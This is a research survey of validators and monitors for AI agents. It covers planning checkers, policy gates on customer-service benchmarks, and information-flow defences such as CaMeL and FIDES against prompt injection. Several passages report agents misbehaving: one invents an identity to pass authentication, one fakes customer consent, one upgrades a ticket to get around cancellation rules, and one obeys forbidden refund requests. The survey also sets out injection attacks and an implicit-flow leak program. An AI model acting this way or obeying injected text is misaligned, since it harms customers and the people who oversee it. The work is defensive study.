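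These gains somewhat overstate how well the loop would work outside a benchmark, because the programs that graded the plans also served as the critics. Outside a benchmark, someone has to write the critics first. GPT-4-Turbo could do this with small fixes by people, although models also make mistakes when they write formal rules. The calendar benchmark's original check was incomplete, in this report's terms, because it accepted only one answer per task although some tasks had several. Gundawar and colleagues rewrote it to accept them all.

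### How well current models plan

All these scores are now out of date. On the 600 Blocksworld tasks of PlanBench, a standard test set, Kambhampati and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved 206 after seeing one example. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model from 2024, solved 587, according to *A Fully Differentiable Neuro-Soft-Symbolic Framework for Perceptual Task Planning* (2026). Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models cannot plan by themselves, but this is no longer true of the best models.

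The strongest evidence comes from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), which tested models on 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some tasks were very large, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Each model had one attempt per task without tools, and VAL checked every plan. For comparison, three classical planners, which are ordinary search programs, had 30 minutes per task.

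Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, more than the best classical planner (234). GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. When random strings replaced all the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, while GPT-5 dropped to 152. One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps.

Newer models make no mistakes on some puzzles. Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, asked seven models for complete solutions to 960 4×4 sliding puzzles whose shortest solutions take 10 to 40 moves. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 each solved all 960, as well as all 240 puzzles in a harder set that needs 50 or 60 moves, though most of their solutions were longer than necessary. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 802 of the 960. Of its 158 failures, 16 included an illegal move, and the other 142 used only legal moves but did not end at the goal.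 A checker that tests preconditions but not whether the plan reaches the goal would have passed those 142.

A model's perfect score on one kind of puzzle is weak evidence of how well it will do on another. In *MindTopo* (2026), a set of puzzles about topology (how shapes connect, regardless of their size or how they are bent), GPT-6 Astra averaged 49.8% on the planning tasks. On the easy level it scored 82%, while people scored nearly 100%. Opus 5.5 had a perfect score on sliding puzzles, but in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) it completed only 48% of 157 planning tasks set in simulated homes and similar settings.

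Models have also been poor at recognising that a task has no solution. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested older models on 50 tasks, ten of them impossible, and the models recognised the impossible ones in fewer than 10% of runs. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation, based on tests of open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Larger models, and those that reasoned at length, were better at judging whether an action was applicable and what it would change, but hardly better at judging which states were reachable at all. It is unclear whether this holds for the largest models. A model that can't recognise an impossible task will use up every round of the loop on it.

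One way to deal with empty results is to ask for a proof that the planner is complete, meaning that it finds a plan for every solvable task in its domain. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), language models write both a planning program for a whole domain and a proof that the program is complete. Lean, a proof checker, then verifies the proof. If the proof passes, an empty result would mean that no plan exists.

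### Do better planners still need the checker?

The case for dropping the checker is stronger than it was in 2024. The best models now solve some puzzles every time, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much weaker model, could already check its own Blocksworld plans nearly as well as VAL. Bohnet and colleagues add that assuming an exact checker is unrealistic for most planning tasks of interest. This is a good reason to improve self-criticism, but it doesn't apply to tasks that have a checker.

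A checker for these puzzles needs a formal world model, and anyone who has one in PDDL can usually give it to a classical planner, which will not make illegal moves. Corrêa and colleagues note that classical planners typically solve tasks within seconds on one processor core, while language models need clusters of specialised chips. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that a classical planner can need far less computation where it works. They argue that the loop also handles problems that no classical planner accepts, with separate critics for whichever parts someone can formalise. They compare this to NASA mission planning, where specialists each review a plan and give it a "no objection". The travel tests are closer to this situation than Blocksworld is.

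However, a perfect test record does not rule out errors, as Cheng and Ling warn. If n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Their 1,200 solutions per model came from three attempts at each of 400 boards, so the limit is between 0.25% and 0.75%, depending on how independent the attempts at each board were. Even at 0.25%, an agent that makes 1,000 plans a day could issue two or three bad ones. The models also handle this kind of puzzle well, but in the comparison with classical planners, even the leading model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed on 115 of the 360 tasks.

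A program can often easily catch the errors that models make. In *PlanningBench* (2026), wrong calculations and assignments, including scheduling mistakes, made up 61% to 84% of each model's substantive errors. People struggle to find such errors in a plan with 1,729 steps, but a checker needs only a few lookups per step.

Better planning reduces how often the checker rejects a plan, but it does not guarantee that a plan is valid, as a sound checker does. Once the rules are written, checking a plan takes very little computation compared with running the model, so there is little reason to skip it. Most of the work is in writing the rules, which the puzzle's designers had already done in these experiments.

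### What puzzles cannot show

In a puzzle, the world model is correct by definition, so a block that the PDDL file lists as clear is clear. A robot may discover only by trying that it can't grasp an object. *SCOPE* (Zhan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes plans that pass a PDDL validator and then fail in execution because the symbolic description left something out. The travel tests have a milder version of this problem. For the trip to Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, GPT-4o-mini booked a "Cozy Brooklyn Room - Next to Pratt Institute". The critics flagged the stay as too short for the room's minimum-nights rule and one breakfast as invalid. They didn't flag the location, presumably because the benchmark's data places the room in Myrtle Beach.

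The goal of a puzzle is also unambiguous. "Red on orange" has one meaning, and the checker tests exactly that. In the meeting tasks, the goal was to meet as many friends as possible, but the checks didn't test for this. Apart from the format check, the only critic in the loop checked for clashes of time and place, so a plan to meet just one friend would have passed.

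## Experiments with agents that follow company rules

Company policies are harder to check than puzzle rules because companies write them in ordinary language, and some of the relevant facts appear only in what a customer types. Researchers mostly study such policies with τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The agent works for a shop or an airline and has a policy document and tools to read and change database records. Another language model plays the customer and reveals its request gradually. At the end, a program compares the database with the correct result.

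The database looks the same whether or not the agent checked the customer's identity before issuing a refund, so the experiments below also check the trace (the list of tool calls with their inputs and results).

### Rules triggered by one action

The simplest design attaches a rule to a single kind of action. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, who is the user's son. The rule looks like this:

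```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Just before any transfer, the program checks whether the recipient is a family member. If not, it pauses and asks the user. (The exclamation mark means "not".) A rule can also stop the agent, run a different action or make the model reconsider.

The developer has to supply the test `is_to_family_member` as ordinary code, and the rule is only as reliable as that code. If the test only checks whether the name "Bob" is on a list of relatives, a transfer to a colleague called Bob goes through without a question.

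Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on code, household robots and vehicles. Its results on business tasks come from later studies that used it for comparison. Many company rules are hard to express in its format because they depend on the agent's earlier actions or on the company's records.

### Rules about the order of calls

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules such as "authenticate the customer before opening an order". Under its version of this rule, the agent can read an order's details only if an earlier call found a customer by email and the order exists and belongs to that customer. Ownership is recorded only in the shop's database, so the tools' developers provide small read-only functions that fetch it.

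Agent-C checks each call while the model is generating its output:

1. The model writes a tool call, and Agent-C makes it rewrite any argument of the wrong type.
2. Agent-C reads the records that the rules refer to.
3. It adds the call to the trace τ and asks Z3, an SMT solver, whether τ and the rules Ψ can both hold. They can if at least one way of continuing the trace satisfies every rule.
4. If so, the call runs. If not, Agent-C discards the call and the model writes another. When the model runs out of attempts, Agent-C records an error and runs nothing.

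Because Z3 checks possible continuations, a rule like "close every file you open" does not stop the agent from opening a file. If the agent then quits with the file still open, Agent-C can only end the session with an error. Schneider proved this limit for liveness properties, since a monitor cannot make an agent act.

Kamath and colleagues prove that Agent-C is sound, which means that if the trace satisfied the rules before a call that Agent-C allows, it still satisfies them afterward. The proof assumes that nothing else changes the records in the meantime, which may not hold in a shop where staff edit the same orders.

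The experiments with Agent-C used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Conformance with Agent-C was 100% in every case. The table gives the other results in percent.

| Model | Tasks | Conformance without a gate | Safe success without a gate | Safe success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Retail | 23.5 | 11.3 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Airline | 34.7 | 12.0 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | Retail | 37.7 | 25.5 | 53.3 |
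| Qwen3-32B | Airline | 35.3 | 17.3 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93.0 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 91.9 | 71.0 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3 | 38.0 | 42.8 |

Agent-C helped the weaker models most, since they broke the rules most often. AgentSpec, with the same policies written in its own format, gave Qwen3-32B 84% conformance and 37% safe success on the retail tasks. On the airline tasks, AgentSpec's safe success was slightly higher than Agent-C's (38.7%), but its conformance was only 79%. With Agent-C, Qwen3-32B took 44% longer per task than with no gate.

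The gate mattered more when customers asked for something forbidden. In one of 34 such tasks, a customer wants a refund sent to PayPal although the order was charged to a credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply, even though its instructions included the policy. Without a gate, it carried out the forbidden request in 29% of such retail tasks. With Agent-C, no model did so in any task.

Two of the rules show how a formal check can be weaker than the policy behind it. The policy allows refunds to the original payment method or "an existing gift card". Kamath and colleagues' formal rule accepts any payment identifier containing "gift_card", so something else has to reject a card that does not exist. The policy also requires the customer's explicit consent to some changes. Z3 cannot determine from a conversation whether the customer consented, so the agent calls a tool named `action_confirmed`,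 which records that the customer agreed, and an agent can satisfy the rule by calling this tool without asking the customer.

### Policies proved in advance

Two other systems move the proof to before the agent starts work. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a language model write the policy as a Python function p, along with a precondition and a postcondition. The system asks the user to settle ambiguities and tests the function on examples. Nagini, a verifier for Python programs, then tries to prove

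{C_pre} p {C_post}

which means that if the precondition holds before p runs, the postcondition holds afterwards. If the proof fails, the model gets the error and revises its work. Once the proof succeeds, the system runs the function before each of the agent's actions.

The proof covers the function but not the accuracy of its inputs. One of VeriGuard's benchmarks concerns an agent that answers questions from intensive-care records, where each user's role allows access to only some databases. Suppose Nagini has proved that the function refuses every request involving a forbidden database. A language model still fills in the function's arguments while the agent works. If one argument lists the databases a question requires and the model omits a forbidden one, the function can approve a question it should refuse.

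VeriGuard can respond to a violation by ending the whole task, blocking only the offending action, returning nothing to the agent, or naming the broken rule and asking for a new plan. The agent learns what to fix only from the last response.

ActGov, described by Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) in *ActGov*, narrows what the language model has to supply. It reduces each proposed call to a record whose fields have a fixed set of possible values. The fields cover questions like whether the task permits this tool, whether an approval is outstanding, and whether an argument came from the user or from untrusted text. Because the number of possible records is finite, Z3 can search all of them for a flaw in the policy P before anyone uses it. For a safety requirement A, it looks for a record r and a decision v such that

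Domain(r) ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v)

This describes a possible record for which the policy's decision would break the requirement. If Z3 finds one, a language model revises the policy. If there is none, ActGov freezes the policy, and an ordinary program applies it to each call, much as commercial policy engines do.

Ordinary code fills in many of the fields, but a language model fills in those that require understanding text. The check can still go wrong on those fields, although the model chooses from only a few values.

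Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov against malicious instructions hidden in the emails and web pages that an agent reads. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks across several applications, it cut the success rate of attacks on the model DeepSeek-v4-pro from 8.6% to 0.7%. The agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks, down from 77% to 60%. Since Z3 had found no flaw in the policy, the remaining attacks presumably succeeded because of a wrong field value or a requirement that nobody had written.

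In a test that reused a policy developed for a different benchmark, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of ordinary tasks because the policy blocked so much unfamiliar work.

### A cancellation checked twice

All these systems check one call at a time. *Soteria* also checks the whole plan, and its main example is a customer who wants to cancel airline reservation RES123. In simplified form, the policy has two rules. The agent must confirm that the customer has not yet flown any of the flights, and it may cancel only within 24 hours of booking. (The full policy also allows cancellation if the ticket is business class, the customer has insurance, or the airline cancelled the flight.)

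The agent writes its plan as a guarded transition system. Each step makes at most one tool call, and conditions called guards determine which step comes next. The agent's first plan is:

| Step | Tool call | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | Read the reservation | CHECK_AGE |
| CHECK_AGE | Calculate the hours since booking | CHECK_RULES |
| CHECK_RULES | None | DO_CANCEL if hours ≤ 24, otherwise NOT_PERMITTED |
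| DO_CANCEL | Cancel the reservation | DONE |

The plan looks sensible, but it doesn't check whether the customer has already flown. The airline's cancellation tool doesn't either, so it would cancel a used ticket.

Soteria translates the plan into conditions for Dafny, the program verifier. Dafny does not try out particular numbers of hours. For each step s, it works with a formula Σ(s) that describes everything known when the plan reaches that step. At DO_CANCEL, for example, Σ includes "hours ≤ 24". Dafny then has to prove three things:

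- Every tool call meets the tool's precondition. For a call to tool a behind guard g, this means Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ Pₐ.
- The plan cannot get stuck. At a step with guards g₁ to gₙ, at least one must hold, so Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ. The guards "≤ 24" and "> 24" cover every case. If the agent had written "< 24" and "> 24", the plan would get stuck at exactly 24 hours. Every step must also be reachable.
- Every policy rule holds wherever the plan can end.

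To check the policy rules, Soteria adds a log of tool calls to the Dafny program. The rule about flown tickets is

∀ c ∈ Cancel, ∃ c′ ∈ NoFlown: c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true

Before every cancellation, a check on the same reservation must have found that the customer had not flown. When the first plan reaches DONE, the log contains a cancellation but no such check, so the proof fails and Soteria reports to the agent which rule caused the failure.

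The agent repairs the plan by adding a flown-status check after LOOKUP. The plan must also act on the result, because if it cancelled regardless, the result could be false on some path and Dafny would reject the plan again.

The log also records where each value came from, so Soteria can enforce a rule that a refund amount must come from a reservation lookup and not be made up by the model.

The proof assumes that the tools behave as their contracts describe, and the plan cannot contain loops. Dafny may also fail to complete a proof. If the agent still has no fully verified plan after eight retries, Soteria goes ahead with the best partly verified one. It therefore relies on a monitor, rather than plan verification, to decide which calls go through. The monitor checks every call when the agent makes it.

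Suppose the agent ignores its plan and tries to cancel right after looking up the reservation. The monitor adds the proposed cancellation to the trace, finds no earlier flown-status check for RES123, blocks the call and reports the missing check. The agent then runs the check, learns that the customer has not flown and tries again, and the monitor allows the cancellation. The monitor doesn't need a theorem prover for this, because the trace contains actual values that it can read through, as VAL does with a puzzle plan. After each call, the monitor also compares the result with the tool's contract. If they disagree, it stops the run, because the proof relied on that contract.

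Throughout the run, the agent sees the remaining steps of its plan. It may depart from them, for instance to look up another reservation when the customer asks. Soteria also has a strict mode that blocks every call outside the plan, but the tests used the more flexible one.

### What the tests of Soteria found

The tests covered 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from a newer version of τ-bench, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs with files, documents and terminal commands. A language model drafted the rules and the developers checked them by hand, which took a few hours per benchmark. For each model, the table compares Soteria's safe success, in percent, with that of the best alternative. The alternatives were no gate, NeMo Guardrails (an LLM judge), AgentSpec, and Agent Behavioral Contracts (ABC), another rule-based monitor.

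| Model | Airline: best alternative | Airline: Soteria | Retail: best alternative | Retail: Soteria | Toolathlon: best alternative | Toolathlon: Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 | 60.0 | 20.2 | 35.1 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 | 62.0 | 38.6 | 45.6 | 2.3 | 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 31.6 | 56.1 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 | 88.0 | 46.5 | 90.4 | 11.6 | 18.6 |

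Soteria's conformance was 100% for every model and benchmark, and no alternative exceeded 93%. On Toolathlon, Soteria reduced the number of tasks completed. Opus 4.6 completed 18.6% of tasks with Soteria and 30.2% without a gate, but without a gate it broke a rule in more than half of the tasks it completed.

To find out which part of the system did the work, the developers added the parts one by one on the airline tasks:

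| Setup | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: safe success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| Plus verification | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| Plus reusable sub-plans | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| Plus monitor | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Plan verification alone prevented few violations, and adding the monitor, which blocks bad calls, brought them to zero. With GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed verification once the agent could build them from sub-plans, so most of the 12 violations in that row probably happened when the agent departed from a verified plan. The monitor also produced most of the gain in safe success. Gemini completed 62% of the tasks with and without the monitor, but without it, Gemini broke rules in well over a third of the tasks it completed.

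Plan verification is more useful for rules that require the agent to do something later. One Toolathlon rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A monitor cannot enforce this, but Dafny can confirm that every successful path through the plan includes that step.

The plan also helped agents finish tasks. Without a gate, Opus 4.6 often gathered everything it needed for a retail task but then passed the customer to a human. It made the change in only 57% of the tasks that required one. With Soteria, whose plan listed the change as the next step, it made the change every time. Its rise from 46.5% to 90.4% therefore came more from finishing tasks than from breaking fewer rules.

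Soteria raised the average cost per airline task from 32 to 80 cents for Opus 4.6 and from 3 to 12.5 cents for GPT-5.4-mini, because it writes a new plan each time the customer replies. A Toolathlon task needs only one plan, and Opus 4.6's cost per task there fell from 97 to 43 cents because the agent wasted fewer steps.

The perfect conformance score shows that the monitor works, but not that its rules match the airline's policy. The developers measured conformance against the same rules that the monitor enforces, so a working monitor scores 100% whatever the rules are. While auditing the results, the developers corrected some wrongly written rules and added missing ones. The rules also cover only what appears in tool calls, so they cannot stop an agent from telling a customer something false.

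In one unguarded run, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a customer to business class so that the reservation would qualify for cancellation, then cancelled it. The policy does not permit this workaround, but the benchmark gave the run full marks. Soteria would have blocked the cancellation because the agent had not checked whether the customer had flown. However, its eligibility rule requires only that an earlier lookup showed business class, so an agent could upgrade the ticket, look it up again, run the flown-status check and satisfy both cancellation rules, and still violate the policy.

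Soteria's advantage in safe success is also less certain than its advantage in conformance. In five repeated airline runs with GPT-5.4-mini and three planning retries instead of eight, Soteria averaged 50.8% safe success and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Conformance still differed clearly, at 100% for Soteria and 91.2% for AgentSpec.

### The "verifier tax"

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about checking each action. They ran τ-bench's 165 tasks three times with each of two small open models in three setups, for 2,970 runs in total. In the simplest setup, the model acts without a check. In the other two, the same model also plans and acts as a verifier, judging each proposed action before taking it. In one of these, the verifier's instructions include the company's safety rules. The table compares the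 setup with those rules to the one without a verifier, in percent of tasks.

| Model | Tasks | Success, no verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Success, verifier with rules | Safe success, verifier with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Airline | 22.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Retail | 21.2 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | Airline | 28.7 | 0.7 | 25.3 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B | Retail | 4.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

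The highest safe success rate in any setup was 5.3%. Planning and verification together also multiplied the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) by 2.0 to 2.8, an overhead called the "verifier tax".

The study's best-known figure is that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of violations. The abstract gives this as a share of actions, while the introduction and conclusion give it as a share of episodes (whole runs). The figure refers to actions, because the results section defines 94.1% as the probability that the verifier stopped a non-compliant tool call, measured per proposal, for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. Dantas and colleagues also report it that way, and warn that the finding rests on a single study.

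A verifier can stop most bad actions and still leave almost no runs free of violations, because a single missed violation spoils a run. The verifier here also had a large gap, because its instructions required it to approve every tool that searches for a customer. This exemption was sensible, since the agent cannot confirm an identity without searching for it, but it let invented names through. In one retail run without a verifier, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The search tool accepted this invented identity, and the agent carried on. The verifier would not have stopped that search. The 94% figure presumably leaves these cases out.

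Sah and colleagues found problems with identifiers or other data in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. Their definition covers any identifier that did not come from retrieved records, so the count may include genuine order numbers that customers typed.

They propose a "strict grounding gate", a program that rejects any identifier missing from earlier tool results. It would have stopped the search for John Doe. However, the first identifier in a conversation normally comes from the customer, so the program would also have to search the customer's messages. This check is easy to make exact, but it shows only that the customer gave the identifier, not that it belongs to them.

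The study also reports that agents rarely recovered after an intervention, meaning a refusal by the verifier or an error from a tool. The recovery rate ranged from 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks to near zero on retail tasks. For GPT-OSS-20B, the near-zero figure rests on very few cases, with only three safety refusals on retail tasks. It succeeded after none of those, compared with 32% of its 25 safety refusals on airline tasks.

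In runs with a verifier, refusals alone did little harm to the success rate. Runs with refusals but no tool errors succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither. Success fell to 7.7% only when a run had both refusals and tool errors. These models failed most tasks whether or not the verifier intervened.

An agent can also recover by properly refusing a request. In one airline run, a customer claimed to have booked ten hours earlier and demanded a full refund. The reservation record showed an older booking, but the agent prepared the refund anyway. The verifier rejected it, and the agent then explained the policy and passed the customer to a human, which was the correct outcome.

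The study did not test a sound validator, because the same language model proposed and checked the actions, and the system let the latest proposal through after three refusals in a row. This rule did little damage. It applied in 28 runs, and ending those runs instead would have removed only one success. The validator's misses and its exemption for searches mattered far more.

### How both studies can be right

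Soteria's monitor blocks every call that would break one of its rules, whereas the verifier in Sah and colleagues' study outputs a judgment. Kamath and colleagues also tested an LLM judge, DynaGuard, and their result supports the idea of a verifier tax. DynaGuard raised Qwen3-32B's conformance on retail tasks from 38% to 77%, but safe success fell from 26% to 10%. On the same tasks, Agent-C doubled safe success to 53%.

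The studies also count different things as violations. Soteria's rules refer only to tool calls, their inputs and their results, so they cannot establish whether a customer gave a name. An agent that invents a name can satisfy a rule that says "authenticate first" if the search finds an account. Sah and colleagues would count the same run as unsafe. The same run can therefore count toward a perfect conformance score in one study and near-zero safe success in the other. Agent-C's ownership rule limits the damage by letting the agent open only the orders of the account it found, but the agent can still access that account.

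Qwen3-8B, which is smaller than both models in the verifier-tax study, reached 42% safe success on retail tasks with Agent-C. This shows that a small model can often complete tasks under a strict gate, so model size alone does not explain the gap. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different simulated customers and definitions of a violation.

Soteria also differs in what the agent learns after an action is blocked. Its monitor reports which rule was broken, and the agent can see the remaining steps of its plan. Rule-based monitors without a plan can reduce how many tasks an agent completes. In Soteria's tests, Opus 4.6 completed 53.5% of retail tasks with no monitor, 44.7% with AgentSpec and 35.1% with ABC, counting completed tasks whether or not it broke a rule. With Soteria it completed 90.4%.

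However, Agent-C provides no plan and still raised safe success for every model tested. No one has run the same sound monitor with and without a verified plan. Soteria added the monitor last, to agents that already had plans, so its results cannot show how much of the recovery came from the plan and how much from a clear refusal.

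## Experiments with agents that run commands and handle untrusted data

Agents that write software or manage files run shell commands, which are harder to check than calls to a single-purpose refund tool, whose arguments show how much money will move and to whom. The command `python build.py` doesn't show which files the script will delete or upload. These agents also read web pages, emails and documents written by strangers, any of which may contain instructions aimed at the agent. A validator must therefore check both what a command does and where its inputs came from.

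Many developers check commands only by comparing their text with a list of forbidden patterns. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a test of 1,709 such lists from GitHub. A language model proposed ways around each list, which were then tested in a sandbox (an isolated environment). Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed, depending on the type of bypass.

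### Prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read during another task. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails tells the agent to ignore its instructions and send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. The model receives both requests as text in one conversation, and it may follow the attacker's.

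*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes attacks on control flow, which make the agent do a different task, from attacks on data flow, which leave the task unchanged but feed the agent false content. For example, a data flow attack could put the attacker's account number on an invoice, so that the agent pays the invoice as asked but sends the money to the attacker.

### Labels for trust and secrecy

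Information-flow control labels data by its source and restricts where labelled data may go. The simplest version has two levels of trust, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), and two levels of secrecy, public (L) and secret (H). The order is T ⊑ U and L ⊑ H, where ⊑ means "may flow to". Public data may go anywhere that secret data may go, but not the other way round. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the more restrictive label:

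T ⊔ U = U and L ⊔ H = H

Labels with this kind of order and combining rule form a lattice. In the email example, the user's request is (T, L) and a stranger's email about the project might be (U, H), so anything derived from both is (U, H).

The gate then checks labels before each tool call, using two basic rules from Costa and colleagues. The first is that a consequential call, such as sending an email, may run only if everything that influenced it is trusted. The second is that data may go only to people allowed to read it. For the second rule, Costa and colleagues replace the two secrecy levels with lists of readers. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read text derived from both.

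These rules stop the injected email, but they also stop the user's own request, because the agent can't send anything once the model has read one untrusted email. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's input shaped its answer, so a sound system has to treat the whole answer as untrusted.

In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed a way around this called the Dual LLM pattern. The main model chooses the tool calls but is given only the name of a variable that holds the emails, not their text. A second, quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the emails and stores a summary in another variable. The main model then issues a call to send that variable's contents to the manager. Because it chose the action and the recipient without reading anything untrusted, both are trusted, and the policy can allow untrusted text in the message body.

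Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built this idea into FIDES and tested it on AgentDojo, the standard benchmark for prompt injection. As *Heads of Security* (2026) explains, AgentDojo pairs ordinary tasks with injected ones in four settings (office work, Slack, banking and travel), and a program checks the final state to see which tasks the agent completed. FIDES stopped every attack when its policies were on. With GPT-4o, it completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent under policy enforcement.

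The guarantee covers only direct flows of data, so someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer something about the secrets that influenced its choices. Costa and colleagues judged a stricter rule impractical because it would resemble Schneider's ban on sending messages after reading a file. FIDES can also let a policy treat a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model as trusted, since an attacker who controls the answer controls only one bit. One bit may still be enough for the attacker if the question is whether to pay an invoice.

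### Fixing the program before reading the data

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, goes further than FIDES by having the main model write the whole plan as a Python program before the agent reads any untrusted data. The clearest account of how it works comes from Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. One of their test requests was to send Julie a summary of all job applicants on Slack. For this, a CaMeL agent could write:

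```
info = query_sql("SELECT * FROM job_applicants_db")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this", info)
send_slack_message(recipient="Julie", message=summary)
```

An applicant might plant an instruction in the database to email everyone's details to an outside address. The quarantined model may follow it, but that model has no tools, and no line of the program sends an email. Data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one.

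This does not stop data-flow attacks, so CaMeL also tracks where every value came from and checks a policy before each tool call. For example, a policy can forbid emailing private data to someone who has no right to read it.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with the policies off and on. They compared it with their own agent, Randori, which also fixes its program in advance. The counts for CaMeL include only the attack runs that finished.

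| System | Tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, GPT-5.2 | Successful attacks, MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | 70.8% | 1 of 240 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0 of 231 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | 75.0% | 64.6% | 2 of 432 | 0 of 432 |

Keeping the program fixed stopped most of the attacks. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a task with an attack, the attack needed a tool call that would never appear in a program for that task. The policies stopped the few attacks that remained, but they also reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. The added protection was not worth that loss on this benchmark, although an attacker who knew that the policies were off would presumably concentrate on data-flow attacks.

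Randori avoids much of the drop in task completion by letting the main model declare in advance that the program may use a particular untrusted value, which Garby and colleagues call endorsement. Without endorsement, MiMo-v2.5 completed 54.2% of the tasks. Randori also implements only some of CaMeL's policies, so part of its advantage may come from checking less.

Both successful attacks on Randori were on the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Labels can't solve this, because the user asked the agent to follow an untrusted file. The system can only refuse the task or trust the file. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) criticises AgentDojo for a similar case, in which the injection overwrites the bill the agent is supposed to pay, so no agent could complete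 the task correctly.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports the same trade-off between security and usefulness. Of the attacks generated for its tests, 17.5% succeeded with no defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, but the agent with CaMeL completed only 27.5% of its tasks. With PromptArmor, a defence that doesn't separate program and data as CaMeL does, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks.

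### Leaks in the tracking

CaMeL's tracking is not sound. Garby and colleagues found that it misses a leak that security researchers have known about since the 1970s. In simplified form, an attacker who wants to learn whether a customer is rich could use this program:

```
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email("attacker", "rich!")
```

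If the balance is above the threshold, the third line sets `tmp` to False, and CaMeL labels `tmp` secret because its value depended on the balance. The assignment in the fourth line then doesn't run, so CaMeL never updates the label of `rich`, which stays public. The last line appears to depend only on public data, so the email goes out. If the balance is low, no email goes out, so either way the attacker learns whether the balance is above the threshold.

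Another leak comes from the loop that reruns the program after an error, because CaMeL does not track labels there. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. A proof checked in Lean shows that Randori's interpreter rules out such leaks, but the proof does not cover values that the model has endorsed.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger gap when several CaMeL agents work together. They split the job-applicant task among an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL. The orchestrator pasted the summary, which contained the injected text, into its instructions to the notification agent. The notification agent treated all its instructions as trusted, so it wrote a program with an extra line that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

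Running CaMeL on each agent leaves a gap, which multi-CaMeL closes by passing instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is low because most of the benchmark's attacks don't exploit the gap.

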